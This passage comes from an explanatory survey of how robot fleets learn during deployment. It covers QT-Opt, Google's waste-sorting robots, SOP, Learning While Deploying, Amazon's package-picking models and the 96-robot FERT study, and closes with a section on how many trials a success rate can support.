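With all these methods, the robot can still get into states it cannot recover from. In one six-hour run, FIND made 456 attempts and needed a person to restore the scene 30 times. In 21 cases an object had landed in an awkward position, in 7 objects had become hard to separate, and in 2 an object was beyond the arm's reach. Fang and colleagues explain that most of these scenes were rare in the VLA's training data, so demonstrations of recovery might have prevented many of the resets, though not the two for objects out of reach.

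These rescues affected only 6.6% of attempts, but they came every 12 minutes on average, and the longest stretch without one was 48 minutes. With someone nearby, each rescue interrupts practice only briefly. A robot left alone overnight would stop practising the first time it needed rescuing, so even a 48-minute stretch would fill only a tenth of an eight-hour night.

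## Training one shared model while a fleet works

When one robot in a fleet gets stuck, the others can carry on practising. A fleet also collects data faster and runs into more kinds of failure than one robot. The hard part is training a single policy on all that experience, preferably while the robots keep working.

### Google's grasping and waste-sorting fleets

Early fleets concentrated on grasping because, as *Physical AI* notes, a robot can check for itself whether it is holding an object. In *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018), seven robot arms at Google tried to lift objects out of bins. They made 580,000 attempts over four months, about 800 robot-hours, including unattended nights and weekends.

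QT-Opt trains a critic but no separate policy. To choose a movement, the system generates 64 random candidates, scores them with the critic, generates 64 more that resemble the best six, and carries out the best of those. The critic can learn from any recorded attempt, so each experiment reused the data from the ones before it. A simple hand-written program with a 15–30% success rate made the first attempts, and the learned system took over once its own success rate reached 50%.

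After training only on the stored attempts, the robots succeeded in 87% of grasps on unfamiliar objects. They then made 28,000 more attempts while training continued, and success rose to 96%. This cut the failure rate by more than two-thirds, although the new attempts made up less than 5% of the data. Kalashnikov and colleagues suggest that fresh practice corrects the critic's overestimates, because the robot tries the overrated movements and records that they fail.

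Herzog, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *Deep RL at Scale*, used a version of the same method in three office buildings. Over two years, 23 wheeled robots visited 30 waste stations and moved misplaced items into the right bins. The project also ran "robot classrooms", where 20 robots sorted waste at 20 stations all day. After each week of collection, the team retrained the policy on all the data so far. The final training set came to 9,527 robot-hours.

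On nine difficult scenes copied from the offices, the final policy sorted 84% of the misplaced objects, compared with 67% for a policy trained only in simulation. Results in the offices were lower. In two deployments during the pandemic, when few people were at work, the robots reduced the weight of misplaced waste by 53% and 52%. In the summer of 2022, when the offices were busier, they reduced it by 39%. The last figure is the most reliable because it covers 277 station visits, while the earlier ones cover 15 and 51.

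The lower figure came from what people threw away, which included overflowing trays, tightly packed items and packaging too large for the gripper. The new rooms were probably not the cause, because when the team set up the same scene in a classroom and in the offices, the robots succeeded 92.7% and 93% of the time.

The offices also supplied little of the training data, about 32,500 episodes compared with 540,000 from the classrooms, because the robots had to wait for people to produce waste. The team therefore used the offices mainly to find out which problems to practise, and rebuilt common office scenes in the classrooms so that robots could repeat them many times.

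### SOP: new policies between episodes

With weekly retraining, a robot can repeat the same mistake for days. *SOP* (2026) describes a system from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot that updates robots sooner. Each robot uploads its recording when an episode ends. A training process in the cloud keeps updating the shared policy and publishes a new version every 25 training steps. The robots usually receive it within seconds or tens of seconds, but they switch to it only between episodes, so the policy never changes during a task. SOP keeps the language model inside the VLA frozen to limit the update to about 780 MB.

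SOP gives each task an equal share of training, even if more robots are working on one than on another. Within a task, it mixes fresh data from the robots with older demonstrations:

share of fresh data = exp(α L_fresh) / (exp(α L_fresh) + exp(L_old))

Here L_fresh and L_old are the policy's average training errors on the two kinds of data over the last 200 steps, and α is a number above 1 that favours fresh data. If α is 2 and the error is 0.5 on fresh data and 0.2 on old data, fresh data gets a share of 69%. If the error on fresh data then falls to 0.1, the share falls to 50%. SOP also keeps the share between 20% and 80%, so the policy always trains on some demonstrations. Such a rule can draw too much inconsistent data, for example when operators correct the robot in different ways, because the inconsistency keeps the error high.

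SOP works with different learning methods, and the team tested it with human-gated DAgger and RECAP. Ten two-armed robots shared one policy. Four restocked groceries, three folded laundry and three assembled boxes. The starting policy was π0.5 fine-tuned on 160 hours of demonstrations. After three hours of practice with human-gated DAgger, it succeeded in 94% to 98% of trials on the three tasks, well above the rate for the same method without SOP.

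RECAP did worse than human-gated DAgger, especially on groceries. *SOP* attributes this to the difficulty of learning a value function for so many products. The value function also stayed fixed while the policy changed, so its estimates may have become outdated.

About 70% of the grocery products in the test had also appeared in practice, so the result is weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar products. The team also reports that throughput roughly doubled, but its measure counts failed attempts as completed, unlike Physical Intelligence's.

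The strongest evidence for fresh data comes from a comparison with extra demonstrations. The team started from a policy pre-trained on half of the demonstrations. Adding 80 more hours of demonstrations raised its success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of practice with SOP raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. The three hours are clock time, so the practice could have taken up to 12 robot-hours with the four robots the team used for such tests.

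More robots also made learning faster, although not in proportion:

| Robots | Time to reach 80% success | Total robot time | Success after 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 174 min | 174 min | 80.5% |
| 2 | 127 min | 253 min | 88.7% |
| 4 | 72 min | 287 min | 92.5% |

*SOP* calls this scaling near-linear. With linear scaling, four robots would have reached 80% in 43 minutes, but they used 65% more total robot time than one robot did. The team doesn't know whether the trend would continue in a much larger fleet.

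### Learning While Deploying

Human-gated DAgger learns from corrections, but most of what a fleet records is robots succeeding or failing on their own. Learning While Deploying, or LWD, uses a similar data system for reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues train one policy for all tasks in four steps:

1. π0.5 trains by imitation on 337 hours of demonstrations. The system keeps a frozen copy of the result, called the reference policy.
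2. The policy, a critic and a value function train on 652 hours of stored data. This includes the demonstrations, 128 hours of attempts by earlier policies, and 188 hours of "play", in which a person steers the robot through situations where it tends to fail. Play counts as failure.
3. The robots work, and people step in when needed. Each recording goes into the online buffer, and corrections are rewarded in the same way as the robot's own actions, by whether the episode succeeded.
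4. The training process draws about half of each batch from the stored data and half from the online buffer, and sends out a new policy every 50 training steps. The VLA's image and language component stays frozen during this step.

Steps 2 to 4 use the same training objectives because a critic trained on old data can otherwise become too cautious to guide the robots well once they start trying new things.

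### An optimistic target that stays within the data

LWD gives a reward only when an episode ends in success, so on a five-minute task the robot takes 9,000 steps before it receives one. With LWD's discount of γ = 0.9999 per step, that reward is worth 0.41 of its full value at the start of the task. With the discount HIL-SERL used for its memory card task, it would be worth practically nothing.

The policy outputs 30 steps at a time, which is one second of movement. Training moves the critic's estimate for each such movement towards

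r + γ³⁰ × (value one second later)

That later value is hard to choose. The system could use the value of the best possible next movement, but the critic might give its highest score to a movement that nobody has tried. Averaging over the recorded movements avoids this problem but gives too low a value, because the data includes hundreds of hours of failure.

LWD chooses a value in between. For each situation, its value function learns the distribution of the critic's scores for the movements that people and robots made there. LWD then takes the τ-quantile of that distribution, which is the lowest score at or below which at least a fraction τ of the recorded movements fall.

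In the charger task, suppose 60% of the recorded movements from a tilted plug were pushes, which the critic scores at 0.2, and 40% were regrips, which it scores at 0.7. The average score is 0.4. With τ = 0.5 the target is 0.2, and with τ = 0.8 it is 0.7, as if the robot will choose the better movement next. If the critic wrongly gave 0.95 to a movement nobody had recorded, the target would not change.

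LWD also adjusts τ to how spread out the scores are:

τ = τ_base − 0.3H

H is the entropy of the distribution, scaled from 0 when all the scores are the same to 1 when they are spread evenly over the range. In the online stage, τ_base is 0.9, so τ is 0.87 if H is 0.1 and 0.69 if H is 0.7. In the offline stage, τ_base is 0.6 and τ averaged 0.52, barely above the median. Most of the optimism is therefore added in the online stage, when the robots can test it.

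Credit for a success also has to pass back to the start of the episode. If each update spans one second, that takes 300 updates on a five-minute task. In the offline stage, LWD uses ten-second spans on long tasks, which cuts the number to 30. It returns to one second in the online stage, where longer spans worked less well. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because longer spans often combine the robot's actions with a person's.

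### Getting the critic's gradient into the policy

Like π0.6, π0.5 uses flow matching to build each movement in several steps. The critic scores only the finished movement, and its gradient shows how to change that movement to raise the score, perhaps by turning the wrist slightly. But each earlier step needs its own direction, as *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (2026) explains, and the critic does not supply one.

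The obvious solution, tracing the gradient back through every step of the policy being trained, is unstable, as Li and Levine (2026) explain in *Q-learning with Adjoint Matching*. If the policy reacts too sharply to small changes, the effect multiplies from step to step. For example, if each of ten steps magnified a change 1.5 times, the total would be about 58 times.

Other methods avoid the problem but have their own drawbacks. Some use only the critic's score and ignore its gradient, which makes learning less efficient. Others compress the policy into a single step, which limits the variety of its movements. Still others apply the critic to half-formed movements, though it has trained only on finished ones.

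Adjoint matching instead traces the gradient back through the frozen reference policy:

1. The reference policy generates a movement, and the system stores every intermediate state.
2. The critic supplies its gradient at the finished movement.
3. The system carries the gradient backwards through the reference policy's steps, which produces a direction for each one.
4. At every step, the policy in training learns to do what the reference policy does, plus a shift in that direction.

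The last step is ordinary training towards fixed targets. Nothing passes backwards through the policy in training, so its flaws cannot multiply. Li and Levine show that training ideally leads to

new policy ∝ reference policy × exp(Q / λ)

where Q is the critic's score and λ controls how far the new policy can move from the old one. If the reference policy pushes the tilted plug 60% of the time and regrips 40%, with scores of 0.2 and 0.7, then λ = 0.2 would raise regripping to 89%. With λ = 2, the value Wang and colleagues use, it would rise only to 46%. On a long task, such small shifts can add up over hundreds of movements.

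The formula also limits what the robot can learn. A movement that the reference policy rarely makes will stay rare unless the critic scores it much higher than the alternatives. Because the reference policy never changes, a correction that shows a completely new way to recover may have little effect, even if the critic gives it a high score.

### Sixteen robots, eight tasks, four hours

Wang and colleagues tested LWD on 16 of AgiBot's two-armed robots. Four robots worked on four grocery tasks, such as restocking a freezer. Three worked on each of the long tasks, which took three to five minutes: brewing tea, making fruit juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes. Four hours of online practice produced about 60 robot-hours of data.

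The grocery scores are ordinary success rates. On the long tasks, trained evaluators scored five to eight sub-steps separately, with 1 for a clean success, 0.5 for a small flaw or one retry, and 0 for failure.

| Method | Groceries | Tea | Juice | Cocktail | Shoes | Long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Human-gated DAgger | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
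| RECAP | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| LWD, offline stage only | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| LWD, both stages | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

With a score of 0.91, the robot could have finished well under or over 91% of its long tasks. If a task had seven sub-steps and each one independently succeeded or failed, the robot would finish about half of its attempts. But if the lost points all came from small flaws and retries, it could have finished every attempt. The scores are better for comparing methods than for predicting how often the robot would complete a task for a customer.

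Offline training, done before the fleet started its four hours of practice, accounts for 0.12 of the 0.19 gain across all eight tasks and about half of the gain on the long ones. It used attempts by earlier policies, so it still depended on robots, but a company with a large archive of failures could get part of the benefit without updating policies during work.

Human-gated DAgger did slightly worse than its starting policy on tea and no better on juice. Wang and colleagues suggest this was because operators corrected the robot inconsistently. The 0.04 difference on tea could also be chance, but the method clearly helped less on the long tasks than on groceries.

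Wang and colleagues' versions of the baselines differ from the originals. Their RECAP uses one threshold for all tasks, whereas Physical Intelligence sets one for each, and it evaluates actions over one-second chunks of 30 steps. It practised for about 120 robot-hours over two rounds, twice as much as LWD, but did not train on LWD's 316 hours of older attempts and play, although RECAP can learn from failures. Their human-gated DAgger, unlike the original, also trains on the robot's own attempts. LWD's lead therefore reflects both a different method and more varied data.

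Wang and colleagues also replaced the value distribution with a single number, trained as in an earlier method called implicit Q-learning. Long-task scores fell from 0.79 to 0.72 after the offline stage and from 0.91 to 0.78 after the online one. Grocery scores hardly changed. In another test, they kept the distribution but fixed τ at 0.52 throughout the offline stage. The average score across all tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.84, the same as with a single number. At least offline, the distribution seems to have helped by showing when to be cautious, although the fixed τ did better on the freezer, the juice and the shoes.

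In a separate eight-hour run, finished episodes became available for training after a median of 41 seconds, and a new policy took 38 seconds to reach a robot. Retraining the policy to correct a mistake takes longer than these two delays combined. Data from a mistake early in a tea-making attempt stays on the robot until the attempt ends, and the policy may then need many training steps and several more examples before it stops making that mistake.

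People still supervised the robots during practice, and LWD does not explicitly model safety. *Learning from Fleet Experience*, covered in the next section, trains 96 robots without new human corrections.

### Published results from commercial fleets

The largest measured results come from warehouses, where robots learn a much narrower skill. Amazon's Robin arms use suction cups to pick packages from piles on a conveyor belt and place them on mobile robots. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that predicts whether a pick will succeed. The system ranks the possible picks by this prediction and carries out the highest-ranked one that the arm can reach without a collision.

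The model trained on about 395,000 picks from hundreds of work cells, and the fleet handled over 200 million packages during the evaluation. The learned ranking did better than hand-written rules, and retraining on more recent data improved it further. Picks under the old rules had always been close to the centre of a package, which would have left the model with little evidence about any other kind of pick, so the team also created a training set that included about 41,000 picks at more random points. *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (2023), by the same team, puts the fleet's total at over two billion packages.

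*Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment, in which a second model learned to adjust the position and angle of each pick. It trained on 1,000 real picks and thousands of slightly altered copies, which the success predictor scored. In test cells built to resemble Amazon's warehouses, the researchers made a million picks with the adjustments and a million without. Missed picks fell from 2.23% to 1.80%, which would be about 21,500 fewer misses a day at five million packages a day.

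However, the robots picked up more than one package at a time slightly more often, in 0.89% of picks instead of 0.84%. The success predictor had learned only about missed picks, so nothing in the training discouraged this. Li and colleagues suspect that a better grip makes it easier to lift a second package by accident. The effect is small enough that an experiment with fewer picks would probably have missed it.

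Amazon is also testing larger models. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025) describes one that uses colour images, depth and object type and is fine-tuned for picking. Unlike LWD, which controls the whole movement, each of these models improves one decision inside a conventionally engineered system.

Public information about how humanoid robots learn in factories consists mostly of company announcements. In November 2025, AgiBot announced that it had used reinforcement learning on a production line at the electronics manufacturer Longcheer. Ubergizmo (2025) repeats the company's claim that the robots adapted to vibration, temperature changes and misaligned parts in "near-production conditions". According to The Robot Report, AgiBot said that robots could learn new skills in tens of minutes and then keep working without getting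 worse. The training time is plausible, since HIL-SERL learned several precise tasks in one to two hours, but showing that performance lasts would take months of counts like Amazon's.

In a post about LWD, Wang and colleagues predict that fleets in homes, shops and factories will supply large amounts of training data. Their own measurements come from four hours of practice on tasks the team set up.

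## Learning from a fleet's own successes instead of human corrections

LWD and SOP both rely on people who watch the robots and take over when something goes wrong. According to Robohub's *interactive fleet learning*, people tire and cannot effectively watch several robots at once. In Fleet-DAgger, Hoque and colleagues tested having robots request help, so that one person can serve ten or more. But doubling the fleet still doubles the number of corrections needed to give each robot the same amount of help.

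In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, published in October 2026, a team from Tsinghua University, AgiBot and Infinigence AI removes human corrections from the last stage of training. The robots copy one another's successful work, and their failures determine which parts of it they copy most. The team calls this Collective Experience Learning and used it to train fleets of up to 96 robots.

### Why more corrected robots did not keep helping

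The team first built a starting policy for each task by fine-tuning π0 on demonstrations and then having operators correct the robots, using human-gated DAgger. They did this with fleets of different sizes, kept the collection time per robot the same, and tested each policy on two robots that had supplied no training data.

With only one robot, corrections reduced the policy's success rate at assembling a stool from 63.3% after demonstrations to 1.7%, perhaps because it had learned the habits of one operator and the surroundings of one robot. Success rose to 80.0% with four or eight robots but fell back to 63.3% with sixteen. On a phone-charging task, success was 59.2% with both four and eight robots.

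The team suggests that people may not have been able to monitor and correct so many robots well, but did not test this. The operators also varied in skill. Six of them had success rates from 25% to 95% when doing a phone-packaging task by remote control, so adding operators may have made the corrections less consistent.

More correction data still helped, however. Combining the data from several fleet sizes produced a phone-packaging policy with 79.2% success, compared with 67.5% for the best single run. The correction data for this one task consisted of 978 successful episodes, with a person in control 58% of the time. At about two minutes per episode, that is roughly 19 hours of human control.

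### Using failures to choose which successes to copy

The algorithm for the last stage is failure-guided experience retrieval fine-tuning, or FERT. It starts from the corrected policy and works as follows:

1. The robots attempt the task on their own. After each episode, an operator marks it as a success or a failure and resets the scene.
2. Successful episodes go into a shared buffer, which holds up to about 50 minutes of recent successful work per robot.
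3. From each failed episode, the system takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint readings, ending a third of a second before the recording stops.
4. It searches every successful episode in the buffer for the stretch most similar to those three seconds, and keeps the ten best matches.
5. It extends each match by a second at both ends and raises the chance that training will draw on it.
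6. The policy trains by imitation on actions drawn from the buffer, and the robots receive a new version every 500 training steps.

The system ignores the last third of a second of an episode because the operator may have been slow to end it, or the robot may have carried on after its mistake. The policy never copies failed actions, and the buffer excludes the earlier demonstrations and corrections, so at this stage the policy copies only actions from robots working alone.

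If a robot lets the charger's plug tilt and fails to insert it, the search might find episodes from other robots in which the plug tilted the same way and still went in. Training then spends more time on what those robots did next. The method needs no critic or value function, and nobody has to mark when the failure began.

### The matching rule

To compare two moments, the system turns each into a vector, z, made from the three camera images and the joint angles. A frozen copy of the VLA's image encoder processes the images, so vectors from different times stay comparable while the policy changes. The system scales the image and joint parts to the same length so that neither dominates.

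The cost of matching a failure to a success is

cost = average over i of ‖z_i − z′_p(i)‖

where z_i is moment i of the failure, z′_p(i) is the moment of the success paired with it, and the bars stand for the distance between the two lists. The match can begin anywhere in the successful episode. Each step forward in the failure must then go one or two steps forward in the success. This keeps events in order and allows for a success that unfolded up to twice as slowly as the failure, but not for one that unfolded faster.

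Suppose each moment were a single number, the plug's distance from the socket in centimetres, and the failure ran 6, 4, 3. One success ran 9, 6, 5, 4, 2, 0. Its best match to the failure is 6, 4, 2, with an average difference of (0 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.33. Another success ran 9, 8, 7, 5, 2, 0. Its best match is 7, 5, 2, with an average difference of (1 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 1, so it ranks lower.

FERT uses the cost only to rank matches, so it keeps the ten nearest however distant they are and gives all ten the same boost. If no robot has recovered from a particular kind of mistake, the search will still return ten stretches, and training will concentrate on actions that may have little to do with the problem.

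### The priority update

The policy learns from one-second chunks of 30 actions. Each chunk in the buffer has a weight, and training draws chunks in proportion to their weights. After every failure that produces a match, the system updates the weights:

new weight = 0.88 × old weight + share of the chunk that lies inside a matched stretch

A new chunk starts with a weight of 0.5. If a match covers all of it, the weight becomes 0.88 × 0.5 + 1 = 1.44. A half-covered chunk goes to 0.94, and an unrelated one falls to 0.44. The fully covered chunk is then 3.3 times as likely to appear in training as the unrelated one. If a second failure matches the same stretch, their weights become 2.27 and 0.39, a ratio of almost six. When failures of this kind stop, the matched chunk's weight halves about every five or six updates, so training shifts to the robots' current failures.

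The team also gives a mathematical argument for training more on the stages where robots fail. Their simplified model treats a task as a chain of independent stages, all of which the robot must complete. Copying one successful action from a stage then raises the overall success rate in proportion to φ², where φ is that stage's failure rate. An example from a stage that fails 30% of the time therefore raises the success rate nine times as much as one from a stage that fails 10% of the time. A successful episode contains every stage, so drawing from successes at random would spend much of the training on stages that the robot has already mastered. The proof covers a single small training step and assumes that the search gives more weight to the harder stages.

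### Results on five tasks

The team tested FERT on five tabletop tasks with AgiBot's two-armed G2 robots. In the longest, phone packaging, the robot takes two to three minutes to put a manual, cable, charger, phone case and phone into a box and close the lid. A trial counted as a failure if the robot skipped a step or did steps in the wrong order, and in most tasks also if it went eight seconds without progress. Each policy had 60 trials on each of the two held-out robots.

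| Task | Robots in FERT's fleet | Demonstrations only | After human-gated DAgger | RLT | RECAP | FERT | Operators by remote control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 35.8% | 98.3% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Folding clothes | 16 | 65.0% | 85.8% | 88.3% | 91.7% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 15.8% | 60.0% | 75.8% | 82.5% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 63.3% | 81.7% | 80.8% | 85.0% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
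| Packaging a phone | 96 | 1.7% | 79.2% | 85.0% | 75.0% | 98.3% | 75.0% |
| Average | | 36.3% | 81.0% | 85.0% | 85.8% | 97.3% | 80.7% |

FERT cut the average failure rate from 19.0% to 2.7%. Most of the gain came from the four harder tasks, since flowers improved by only one success in 120 trials. The corrected policies did about as well on average as the operators, 81.0% against 80.7%, which fits the idea that copying people rarely takes a robot far beyond them, though the two differ by up to 12 points on individual tasks. FERT beat the operators on every task.

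FERT's lead over RLT and RECAP is harder to interpret because the methods had very different amounts of data. RLT trained on one robot for 30 to 100 episodes per task, and RECAP had a single round with 48 to 559 new episodes. FERT's 96-robot run collected 9,834 episodes, using a great deal of robot time in place of skilled human steering. On phone packaging, FERT with 16 robots succeeded 86.7% of the time, hardly more than the 85.0% RLT reached after about 40 episodes on one robot. A person controlled RLT's robot for roughly 40% of that training.

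FERT also copies whatever a successful robot did, including hesitations and repeated grasps. Its training objective does not reward speed, unlike those of RECAP and HIL-SERL. The team measured success, so it is unclear whether the robots became faster.

Wang and colleagues argue in their post on LWD that filtering a fleet's experience down to good behaviour wastes much of it, since failed attempts, partial progress and recoveries can also teach the policy. FERT uses failures in its search, but it cannot learn directly that an action was bad. Nobody has compared FERT with LWD on the same tasks. LWD trains one policy for eight tasks, while FERT trains a separate policy for each task.

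### What happened as the fleet grew

The gains depended heavily on fleet size. On phone packaging, the team tried human-gated DAgger with up to 16 robots and FERT with up to 96. The two methods started from different policies, so the columns show how each one scales but can't be used to compare them directly.

| Robots | Human-gated DAgger (starting at 1.7%) | FERT (starting at 79.2%) |
|---|---|---|
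| 1 | 1.7% | not tested |
| 4 | 32.5% | 50.8% |
| 8 | 65.0% | 70.8% |
| 16 | 67.5% | 86.7% |
| 32 | not tested | 92.5% |
| 64 | not tested | 95.0% |
| 96 | not tested | 98.3% |

With eight robots, FERT made the policy worse on two tasks. Phone packaging fell from 79.2% to 70.8% and stool assembly from 81.7% to 75.0%. With two robots, phone charging dropped from 60.0% to 40.0%, although four robots raised it to 90.0%. The team attributes the drops to small fleets not collecting enough varied successes to cover the ways the policy fails. Leaving the demonstrations and corrections out of the buffer may add to the problem, because the policy then trains only on a small fleet's narrow set of recent episodes.

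Failures in 120 phone-packaging trials fell from 16 with a fleet of 16 robots to 9 with 32, 6 with 64 and 2 with 96. The differences between successive fleet sizes could be due to chance, but the overall drop is large.

Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so the larger fleets also had more data. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of many different robots from the benefit of more episodes. A company with 16 robots could get the same result by running them six times as long if the number of episodes is what matters, but not if the variety of robots matters more.

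### How much depends on the search

The team removed or changed parts of FERT on phone packaging with 16 robots, where the full version scored 86.7%.

| Change | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 86.7% |
| Draw from successes at random, without matching failures | 64.2% |
| Do not extend the matches by a second at each end | 57.5% |
| Weights fade faster (0.80 instead of 0.88) | 70.8% |
| Weights fade more slowly (0.95) | 82.5% |
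| New policy every 100 training steps instead of 500 | 75.0% |
| New policy every 1,500 training steps | 80.0% |

With 16 robots, copying the fleet's successes without the search left the policy 15 points below its starting level of 79.2%, which supports the team's claim that it matters which successes the policy copies. Leaving out the extra second after each match did even more harm, perhaps because a match covers the run-up to a failure and the actions that avoided the failure come just after it.

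Four of the six changes left the policy worse than it started, including small ones such as lowering 0.88 to 0.80. Another team using FERT on a new task might have to tune these settings before seeing any gain. The update frequency result also gives some reason to doubt that the shortest possible retraining delay is best. SOP and LWD both publish new policies more often than any setting tested here, but FERT did worse when it updated every 100 training steps than every 500. The team suggests that very frequent updates leave too little experience from each version of the policy.

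### A day with 96 robots

The largest run lasted from 10:37 to 18:30, with an hour's break for lunch. The fleet finished 24 episodes a minute. Episodes lasted a median of 3.2 minutes, and each robot completed between 45 and 222.

The team recorded 30 faults on 22 robots. Nineteen began with a computing or network problem, such as a computer running out of memory, nine with hardware such as joints, batteries or sensors, and two with a robot that was not ready to start. Some affected several robots at once. If faults that began within two minutes of each other count as one event, the fleet had one event every 22 minutes. The fleet lost 8.3 of its 660 robot-hours to faults, or 1.3%. In the ten minutes after a typical event, it completed 99% as many episodes as in the ten minutes before, and this figure never fell below 88% for any event.

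The loss stayed small because the system restarted only the affected robot. If the whole system had to restart after each event, the share of time left for collecting data would be

share = 1 / (1 + N × λ × t)

where N is the number of robots, λ is the rate of fault events per robot and t is the restart time. The team measured λ at 0.0288 per robot-hour, so 96 robots have about 2.8 events an hour. With a five-minute restart, the share is 1 / (1 + 2.8 × 5/60), or about 81%. With 1,024 robots it would be 29%, because faults would come about eleven times as often and each one would stop every robot. With local recovery, the expected loss stays at 1.3% for a fleet of any size, provided that each robot's fault rate does not change. The calculation leaves out failures that would stop everyone, such as losing the connection to the cloud.

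Waiting for slow robots would have reduced data collection even more than full restarts. The team replayed the day's records as if every policy update had to wait for one new episode from each robot. Under that rule, the fleet would have collected only 33% as many episodes, since each round would last as long as the slowest episode or the longest pause.

Local recovery carries a risk because the cloud computes the robots' movements. When a robot's control program crashes, a movement meant for the old program may arrive after its replacement has started. The robot would then act on an outdated view of the scene, or the system would store the movement with the wrong camera images and train on the pair without raising an error. To prevent this, the system gives every program a unique identity and discards replies addressed to an earlier one. Each episode also stays at the robot's site until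 an operator has labelled it, so a crash loses at most one episode. In one case, a robot lost contact with a motion sensor at 11:24 and was collecting data again at 11:37, while the rest of the fleet kept running.

Outside the lunch break, an average of only 65 of the 96 robots were moving. Faults accounted for little more than one of the 31 idle robots, and most of the rest were probably waiting for someone to reset the scene.

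### The human work that remains

Collective Experience Learning removes the need for skilled operators to steer robots during the last stage, but someone still has to mark the outcome of each episode and put the objects back. Over the day, the fleet needed about 1,400 labels and 1,400 resets an hour. Each robot finishes an episode about every four minutes, so if labelling and resetting took one minute per episode, one person could serve four robots and the fleet would need 24 people. Like corrections, this work grows in proportion to the fleet, though it takes less skill.

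Vision-language models could take over some of the labelling, as one does in FIND, and pairs of reversible tasks could remove some resets. The team has not tried either with FERT. Wrong labels would be harmful because a failure marked as a success goes into the buffer as an example for every robot to copy.

The table compares this division of work with that in three earlier systems: HIL-SERL (Luo and colleagues), RECAP (Physical Intelligence) and LWD (Wang and colleagues).

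| System | Corrections | Success labels | Resets | Safety watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | An operator, less often as the policy improves | An image classifier, trained on examples that a person collected | A scripted movement or the operator | The operator, with a controller that limits contact force |
| RECAP | An expert, in some episodes; none for T-shirts and shorts | People | People | The expert, in the episodes he or she monitors |
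| LWD | Operators, when they judge it necessary | A success or failure mark for each episode; source not stated | Not stated | Operators can take over; the learning method does not model safety |
| Collective Experience Learning | Nobody in the last stage; operators while building the starting policy | Operators, one mark per episode | Operators | Operators |

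## Testing whether the gap has closed

The 96-robot run in *Learning from Fleet Experience* produced a policy that packed a phone correctly in 118 of 120 trials. Before relying on it, a user would need to know how closely those trials matched the robot's intended workplace and how rare a failure 120 trials can detect.

### Four kinds of test

The easiest test uses the same robot and scene as training, which is fair for a robot that will stay in that setting. A test on a held-out robot, one that supplied no training data, adds the small differences between individual arms. Those differences alone cut the success rate of Lee and colleagues' box-moving policy from 98% to 18%. A test with new objects shows whether a robot has learned to pick up mugs or only the mug it practised with. A test at a new site changes the lighting, furniture and camera positions together. It comes closest to what a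 customer will get, but its failures are harder to trace to a cause.

The main studies of learning on the job mostly ran the easier tests.

| System | Held-out robot | New objects | New site |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | No | No | No |
| RECAP | No separate test | Unfamiliar laundry, with no count of failures | One home, with no count of failures |
| LWD | No separate test | Grocery products varied, with no separate score for new ones | Store layouts varied, with no separate score |
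| Collective Experience Learning | Two robots, 60 trials on each | No | No |

In Collective Experience Learning's clothes-folding task, the robots practised on pink, green and blue garments, and the testers used the same three colours. Google's older fleets faced harder tests. QT-Opt achieved its 96% grasp success rate on unfamiliar objects, and the waste-sorting robots worked in offices where the researchers did not choose what went into the bins.

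Two held-out robots are also a small sample. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, one phone-charging policy trained on corrections from eight robots succeeded in 43 of 60 trials on one held-out robot and 28 of 60 on the other. The 59% average describes neither robot well, and a third could easily score above or below both.

### How much a number of trials can prove

A policy that succeeds in 118 of 120 trials could have a true success rate somewhat above or below 98.3%. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. *Learning from Fleet Experience* uses the Wilson interval, which works well near 100%:

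centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96. For 118 successes in 120 trials, the centre is 0.968 and the half-width is 0.027, so the interval runs from about 94.1% to 99.5%.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 95.0% | 76.4% to 99.1% |
| 118 of 120 | 98.3% | 94.1% to 99.5% |
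| 1,180 of 1,200 | 98.3% | 97.4% to 98.9% |

The range matters more when the robots run many episodes. The 96 robots completed 9,834 episodes in one day, so at that volume a true success rate of 99.5% would mean about 49 failures a day, and a rate of 94.1% would mean about 580.

Comparing two good policies takes even more trials. If one policy truly succeeds 95% of the time and another 98%, a team needs nearly 600 trials of each to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Most comparisons in this field use 20 to 120 trials.

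A policy can succeed in every trial and still have a nonzero failure rate. If it fails with probability f, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, so HIL-SERL's 100 successes in 100 trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%.

To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 100,000 episodes, a team must run about 300,000 episodes. At 9,834 episodes a day, this takes a fleet about 30 days. A single robot working at the fleet's average pace per robot would need about eight years.

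Thirty days of results describe a policy only if it stays the same throughout. A fleet learning with FERT receives new versions throughout the day, so no version runs for nearly that long. A team could treat the old counts as rough evidence about the new version, but an update can introduce new failures. The calculation also assumes that every episode is an independent sample of the conditions the robot will face. If all 300,000 episodes happen on the same tables under the same lights, they provide little evidence about a kitchen with a white floor.

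### Four measures and how they mislead

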